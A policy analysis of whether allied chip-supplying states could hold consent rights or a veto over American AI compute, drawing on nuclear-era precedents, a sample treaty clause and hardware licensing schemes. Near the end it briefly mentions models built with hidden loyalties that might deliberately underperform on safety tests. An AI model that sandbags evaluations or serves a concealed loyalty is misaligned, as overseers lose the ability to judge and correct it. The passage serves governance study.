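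American rules also protect the supply to American customers. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, exporters selling some advanced chips to China must certify that the sales will not divert foundry capacity anywhere in the world from chips for American users. This condition on the companies that order the chips puts American customers ahead of Chinese ones at factories in Taiwan.

TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024. It has since promised to invest $165 billion in the United States. That first factory took more than four years with TSMC's full cooperation, so replacing most of TSMC's output without the company's help would probably take longer. Samsung and Intel could cover part of the gap sooner, but designers would have to adapt their chips to a different manufacturing process.

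### Japanese materials and equipment

Japanese companies supply most of the world's advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print circuits. Tokyo Electron dominates the market for machines that apply it, and Lasertec makes equipment for inspecting the patterns. The Japanese government can require export licences for all of these under its foreign exchange and trade law, and in 2023 it began requiring them for 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

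Japan has used this power against another American ally. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it began requiring individual licences for three chip materials bound for South Korea, including photoresist. Japan cited weak South Korean export controls. It approved some shipments within weeks, and South Korean factories kept running while their government paid for domestic alternatives. Japan eased the restrictions in 2023.

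The case suggests that a material is easier to replace than a lithography machine, though a factory still has to test each new chemical, which can take a year or more. Replacing Japanese equipment would probably take several years. A similar move against Washington would be risky for Japan because it relies on American protection, and the United States could respond by restricting the American technology that Japanese companies use.

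### Korean memory

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of it. South Korean law lets the government require permits for strategic goods and approve transfers of important chip technology abroad.

South Korea's position is weaker than those of the other three because Micron, an American company, makes the same product. Micron could not replace its rivals quickly, since a new memory factory takes two to four years to build and equip, but the United States already has the expertise.

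The United States also has direct leverage over the Korean companies. Since December 2024, its rules have restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China even when the memory comes from South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix need American permission to bring new equipment into their large factories in China. In 2025 the United States replaced their standing permission with yearly approvals, the reverse of what it did for Japanese reprocessing in 1988.

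### Conditions on use inside the United States

The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have no public law, licence or agreement that restricts how American companies use advanced chips in the United States. The four governments have used their export powers in this industry mainly against China, often at Washington's request. They can refuse to supply, which would do them great harm, but they have not made supply conditional on a promise about use.

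Australia did obtain such a promise from the United States for its laser enrichment technology. A Dutch data centre must now ask Washington before it rents the computing power of 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, but an American company that trains a model on chips printed with Dutch machines has no similar duty to The Hague. Private contracts might contain unpublished restrictions, but those would be promises between companies, and a government could not enforce them as its own consent right.

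## Could allies hold a veto over American AI compute?

Several researchers have proposed giving American allies some control over how the United States uses AI compute at home. The strongest version would be a reverse veto, where the more powerful state needs a weaker ally's consent. The aim is to stop a small group, including an elected government, from acting alone to seize or keep power with the most advanced AI.

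*AI-enabled coups*, by Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how AI could make coups easier. Today a leader needs soldiers to cooperate in a coup, and in mature democracies they rarely do. Military AI could remove that obstacle if a leader had systems built to obey only him, or if someone at an AI company secretly made them loyal to himself. A few people could also keep exclusive access to the models that are best at hacking and strategy.

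Forethought relies mainly on domestic checks such as legislatures, courts, auditors and company boards. But a government that wanted to escape those checks might control the agencies that are supposed to raise the alarm. An allied government doesn't take orders from the American president, so it could refuse consent. Governments created nuclear consent rights to keep recipients from making bombs, so the nuclear record can show how such rights work, but not whether one could stop a coup.

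### Which proposals include a veto

The proposals in *AI-enabled coups* would mostly give allies a voice. The paper recommends telling allied countries about AI capabilities and safeguards where possible, and having allies help oversee any centralised American project. It also suggests sharing decisions through international agreements like the Quebec Agreement of 1943.

In the Quebec Agreement, Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised "that we will not use it against third parties without each other's consent" (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*). Britain therefore held a veto over American use of the bomb. It consented to the bomb's use against Japan in July 1945 and gave up the veto in January 1948.

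Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies jointly build data centres and train the largest models. Allies would help pay and contribute chips, energy and researchers. Belfield expects Washington to consult allies but make the decisions itself, because it would not want to risk being outvoted or deadlocked. An ally that disagreed could object or leave, but could not stop a training run.

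The proposal closest to a reverse veto is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a short research note whose author expects many of the details to be wrong. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that governments founded to own a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project because AGI would have mainly commercial uses.

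The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and so decide most questions. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision, but no single ally could.

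The note also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States breaks the agreement. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and unlocking a model would require six founders. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project.

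The draft treaty attached to the note is much weaker. It leaves out the kill switches and the founders' separate vote, and requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions. Companies may buy shares but cannot vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent available to non-founding members, and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough to make every major decision alone.

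Other proposals would build the control into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure containing an extra processor that checks how an AI chip is used and can enforce rules. A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), discusses using this for a mutual veto between blocs of states. In the simplest version, each bloc could disable much of the others' compute by refusing to renew the chips' operating licences. A narrower version would cover only new kinds of training run or much larger deployments. According to the paper, blocs would probably use the veto rarely, and mostly as leverage to make the leading states slow down or share technology.

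Belfield describes a similar method, in which chips start a frontier training run only after every party has approved it cryptographically. He calls this "akin to distributing a veto", but presents it separately from his joint project, as a way to make smuggled chips useless. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes chip licences and computing caps to enforce a worldwide pause on the largest training runs. That would bind everyone to a common limit without giving any ally its own veto.

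### Attaching consent to supply

An ally could make its consent a condition of selling something that the American chip industry needs. The closest model is the Washington Agreement on Urenco's centrifuges, in which the United States accepted limits on what it does with European machines and their products. No government has proposed such a clause for AI. For Dutch lithography machines, one might read:

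1. "Covered items" are lithography machines from the Netherlands, advanced chips that companies make with them, and AI models that anyone trains or runs on those chips.
2. The United States shall ensure that nobody under its jurisdiction, including its own government, uses covered items to obstruct a lawful election, legislature or court, or to keep anyone in office unlawfully.
3. The United States shall obtain the Netherlands' written consent before a government body takes exclusive control of more than 100,000 covered chips.
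4. Sales of computing power on ordinary commercial terms, including to government bodies, need no consent.
5. The United States shall report every three months on who controls each data centre above that size, and shall admit inspectors at 48 hours' notice.
6. If the United States breaks these terms, the Netherlands may, after seven days of consultation, suspend machines, spare parts and servicing for factories that supply American customers.
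7. Paragraphs 2 and 3 continue to apply to covered items after the agreement ends.

The first paragraph names AI models as products, to avoid a dispute like the one over tritium. The fourth paragraph exempts ordinary commerce, much as the Euratom agreement exempts electricity that reaches a military base.

Suppose a president who has lost an election orders a cloud company to hand 200,000 chips to a secret project. The project will spend 100 days training a model to run surveillance and command drones. The president does not ask for Dutch consent. On day 30 an employee tells the Dutch government. The White House says the project is for national defence, and consultations fail on day 37.

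The Dutch would find it hard to prove a breach of the second paragraph, because a breach depends on what the president intends. They could prove a breach of the third from the number of chips and the lack of a request for consent. The main advantage of a consent right over a simple ban is that the holder doesn't have to wait for the harm or prove a motive.

The Netherlands then suspends shipments of machines and parts. The 200,000 chips keep running, and training finishes on day 100. Factories keep making chips on the machines they already have until they run short of parts. The suspension puts future American chip supplies at risk but does not stop the project.

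The Netherlands would also need Taiwan's cooperation, since many of the Dutch chipmaking machines are there. It would have to require Taiwan to ship chips only to countries that had accepted the Dutch conditions, much as the United States restricts retransfers of nuclear fuel. If the United States refused the conditions, Taiwan would have to withhold chips from it despite relying on American weapons.

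#### Why Washington might agree

The US government would have a strong reason to sign, because American industry could not replace Dutch lithography for about ten years. The clause would also constrain a law-abiding administration very little, because it does not restrict commerce and applies to uses that few governments would admit to planning. Such an administration might even want to bind its successors.

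The third paragraph would be harder for Washington to accept. The armed forces may have lawful reasons to control 100,000 chips, and Washington would not want to explain them to The Hague. A higher threshold would be easier to accept, but it would let a group that needed fewer chips act without consent.

The United States would have reason to stay in the agreement as long as its companies needed new machines, parts and servicing. But it could retaliate by withholding American parts or military protection. It would probably also pay for a domestic replacement, as it did when it wanted enriched uranium free of European conditions.

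The ally would have more leverage if other suppliers joined it. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all asked for the same clause, American companies could not avoid it by switching suppliers. Forethought suggests that a small group of democracies form a coalition before approaching Washington. Each member would still be tempted to drop the clause in exchange for a better trade or defence deal.

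### Keys from Washington

The United States could also give keys to allies that supply nothing essential. Forethought's list of founders includes the Netherlands and Japan because chip production depends on them, but it includes New Zealand because that country already shares intelligence with the United States. Taiwan supplies more than any of them, yet Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely.

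In a licensing scheme, each chip would check for a current, digitally signed licence and stop if it had none. Suppose the licences last 30 days, and allies learn of the president's secret project on day 30. If they refuse the next renewal, the chips would stop by day 60. With seven-day licences, they would stop by day 37. In either case, the refusal would interrupt the 100-day training run, whereas the Dutch suspension of supplies did not.

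The designers would have to decide how many allies it takes to stop the chips. Suppose each of nine governments has a 2 per cent chance each year of wrongly triggering a shutdown, through error, hacking or foreign pressure. If any one can do it alone, the chance of at least one wrong shutdown in a year is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent. If four must act together and their mistakes are independent, the chance falls to about one in 50,000. In practice they would not be fully independent, because a hacker or a hostile state could target several governments at once. Requiring four also means a president needs to win over only five of the eight allies to keep the chips running.

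Trustworthy hardware for such a veto does not exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) considers chips that run only workloads with a valid signature, rating their feasibility as medium and putting them two to five years away. It also warns that existing chips would be very hard to protect against tampering. An American government could therefore keep older chips out of the scheme unless the agreement required their removal.

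#### What would keep Washington in

Forethought lists several reasons for the United States to join: allies would share the cost, supply researchers and promise chips. Belfield adds that a joint project would frighten rivals less, because an American president would find it hard to persuade allies to join a surprise attack. These are good reasons to include allies, but most don't require giving them keys. Washington could get much of the money and talent through Belfield's consultative project.

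Domestic politics gives a better reason for keys. Members of Congress could use foreign key-holders as an outside check on a future president they fear, especially if they doubt that American courts could act in time. They would have to persuade a president to sign the agreement, or have enough votes to override a veto.

It is harder to say what would keep a later government in the arrangement. A president who meant to stay in office illegally would have the strongest motive to get rid of the keys. That president could order engineers on American soil to replace the locked chips or their software, and an ally that supplied nothing could only protest the order.

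The half of the data centres outside the United States would be more useful to the allies. A host government could cut off their electricity without relying on special chips, so if Washington seized the data centres on American soil, it would lose the other half of the project's compute. But this also shows that a granted key is most useful when the ally controls something physical. Belfield also notes that spreading a project across sites can slow training. In one experiment, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train.

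The Quebec Agreement is a warning for allies who want such a veto. Britain's veto lasted less than five years, and according to Belfield, the United States otherwise excluded Britain and Canada from decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

### How both approaches compare with the nuclear record

The nuclear cases suggest five conditions that make a consent right effective.

| Condition | Consent attached to supply | Keys from Washington |
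|---|---|---|
| Scarce supply | Strong for Dutch lithography, weaker for Korean memory | Absent, unless the ally also hosts data centres |
| Few alternatives | Lasts until the United States builds a replacement | Washington can run ordinary chips without keys |
| Traceability | Good for chips, poor for models | Good if the hardware resists tampering |
| Continuing need | New machines, parts and later generations of chips | Regular licence renewals |
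| Credible response to breach | Suspend supplies, with delayed effect and a risk of retaliation | Refuse renewal, with quick effect if the lock holds |

Allied chip suppliers are harder to replace than uranium sellers. Belfield finds that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Canada used its uranium to win a veto over European reprocessing, and the Netherlands has at least as good a commercial basis for seeking one over American AI compute. But Canada had to go a year without sales, and no chip supplier has shown that it would accept such a loss in a dispute with Washington.

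Chips are easier to trace than uranium because each one can be identified individually. Belfield proposes a registry and random audits. Obligations on uranium can pass to the plutonium made from it, and inspectors can weigh both. But a model is a file, so someone could train it on chips covered by an agreement, then copy it and run it on chips without conditions. Inspecting the original would not show how many copies existed.

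Allies also lack the threat of sabotage that rivals may have. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states can deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Forethought thinks that even some friendly countries might make such threats if AGI seemed close. But an ally under American protection could more credibly threaten to suspend supplies.

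### How compute differs from nuclear fuel

Reactors use up their fuel, so a supplier regularly gets another chance to refuse, but AI chips keep working for years after delivery. A company needs new chips to keep up with its competitors, while a group trying to seize power may need only a few months' use of the chips it already has.

The use of AI compute can also change much faster than the use of nuclear material. A country that wants plutonium needs a reprocessing plant, which takes years to build and can be watched by inspectors. A data centre operator can switch from answering customers' questions to training a model within hours, and the building looks the same from outside. Governments allow months for nuclear consultations, which would be far too long for compute.

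A single data centre may serve a hospital, a bank and an intelligence agency, so an ally that shut it down over a breach would harm people who had nothing to do with the breach. A reprocessing plant has a narrower purpose, so suspending its work harms fewer outsiders.

A chip can't solve this problem by judging the purpose of each use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a model that searches for flaws in software. The calculation is the same whether the owner wants to repair the flaws or an attacker wants to exploit them. A chip could enforce a limit on size, location or licence, but people would have to judge the purpose.

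### Four designs for consent

#### Case by case

With case-by-case consent, allies would approve each large training run or military deployment before it started. Belfield wrote in 2024 that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Approving those runs is manageable in theory, but a reviewer may need substantial access to a company's algorithms. American companies would not want to give that access to governments that support their competitors.

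Approving only training runs would also miss some of the danger. A company might train a model for ordinary business, and a government could later use it to plan arrests or control weapons. Allies would therefore have to approve major changes in deployment too, which happen more often than training runs and are harder to define.

#### Advance consent with suspension

Allies could approve ordinary commercial work in advance and keep a right to suspend that approval. This suits data centres with many users, because nobody has to ask permission for each job. The suspension rights in nuclear cooperation agreements, with their consultations and narrow grounds, would be too slow.

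An AI agreement could tie suspension to events that are easy to observe, such as a cancelled election, the forced closure of a legislature or a refusal to admit inspectors. After such an event, the licences could expire within days unless enough allies renewed them. The drafters would have to exclude ordinary political disputes from this list, or allies could use the licences to bargain over tariffs.

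#### A ban on named uses

The United States has already promised Australia not to use Australian laser enrichment technology for any military purpose. A similar promise for AI could borrow from the rules in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*. Under these rules, no individual may control enough military AI to stage a coup, nobody may build secret loyalties into a model, and government AI may not serve a political party's interests.

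Washington could accept such a ban more easily than a veto, because no foreign government would have to approve its plans. But the ban would depend on detecting hidden loyalties, which is hard. Forethought also admits that its rules are hard to write, since some steps towards a coup may be legal and people can disagree about what the law requires.

#### Reciprocal consent

The United States could receive the same rights over allied data centres that allies receive over American ones. This would be fairer and would also guard against coups in allied countries. Allies would give up fairly little, because Washington already controls some uses of their chips through its export rules.

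In practice, the United States would have to request consent most often, whereas Japan makes nearly all the requests under the US–Japan agreement. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together account for about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI. American negotiators would notice that equal terms would bind their own country more.

Of the four designs, advance consent with short licences comes closest to stopping a coup in time, but it depends on hardware that nobody has proved secure. A ban on named uses is the only one governments could adopt soon. Adding to it the duty to ask allies before a government body takes over a very large block of chips would give them an early warning, even if they couldn't enforce a refusal.

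### The case for a reverse veto

Supporters can point out that the United States already accepts conditions from Australia and from Urenco's governments in exchange for what they supply. Advanced chipmaking equipment is harder to replace than uranium, so it is not absurd for allies to ask for similar conditions.

An allied veto could also work when domestic checks had failed. A president can dismiss an inspector general or pressure an American company, but cannot dismiss the Dutch prime minister. If several allies held vetoes, a would-be dictator would have to deceive, threaten or persuade several governments at once. Even a slow or unreliable veto could discourage the officials and engineers whose help the would-be dictator needed.

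Allies would also do better to ask early, because they have the most leverage while the American industry still depends on their machines and factories. Once the United States has built replacements, or one project has a large lead, allies will have little left to withhold.

### The case against

The main difficulty is that the veto is least reliable against the government it is meant to stop. A government prepared to ignore an election would also ignore a treaty, and it would control the police, the data centres and the chips inside them. The nuclear agreements work largely because the parties bound by them want to keep trading and to be seen as law-abiding, but a desperate president may no longer care about either.

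Key-holders could also misuse their power by threatening a shutdown to win a trade dispute, and a hostile state might blackmail or hack the weakest of them. Americans did not elect these governments and could reasonably object to letting them shut down compute that hospitals and defence rely on.

The nuclear record also contains no good precedent for enforcement. There is no documented case of Australia refusing consent, and the United States showed restraint over tritium partly because of its own interests as a supplier. It has no comparable reason to let allies decide how its government uses AI.

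A joint project could add to the danger. *AI-enabled coups* warns that centralising AI development would leave the military and government dependent on one provider, with no comparable rival able to check its models for secret loyalties. Forethought's later proposal accepts a near-monopoly to gain time to slow development down, and relies on the founding members to restrain one another. If their controls failed, whoever captured the project would face fewer competitors than they would today.

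On balance, these objections defeat a general veto over American compute. They are weaker against allies placing a narrow condition on what they supply, or controlling data centres on their own soil. An ally could enforce either measure with things it physically controls. Neither would reliably stop a coup, but each would make one riskier to attempt.

### Testing without a veto

Allies already have some access to American models but no right to block their release. Since 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested some models before release, including OpenAI's o1, which it examined jointly with its American counterpart. The companies give access voluntarily. The institute can report a danger and suggest changes, but it cannot forbid a release.

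According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the two governments also published a joint assessment of a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, on 23 July 2026, a week after its launch and before the deadline for releasing its full weights. The testers compared Kimi's hacking ability with that of leading American models, which they ran with some safeguards switched off, an option ordinary customers do not have.

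Testing gives an ally information it would need before using a veto. It could also reveal that a company's best model was far more capable than the public knew. But an ally that tests one version learns little about what a government later does with another, and a model with a hidden loyalty might deliberately perform badly on the test. To detect a secret government project, allies would also need to know who was using the largest data centres.

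Access can also end suddenly, as it did for two Anthropic models in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access. Such a guarantee would protect an ally's hospitals and researchers from a sudden cut-off and might also secure access for its testers, but it would give the ally no say over American use.

Belfield suggests that regulators could eventually require a model to pass independent tests before release. A British regulator with that power could keep an unsafe American model off the British market. The company could still run it in the United States, and the American government could still use it there.
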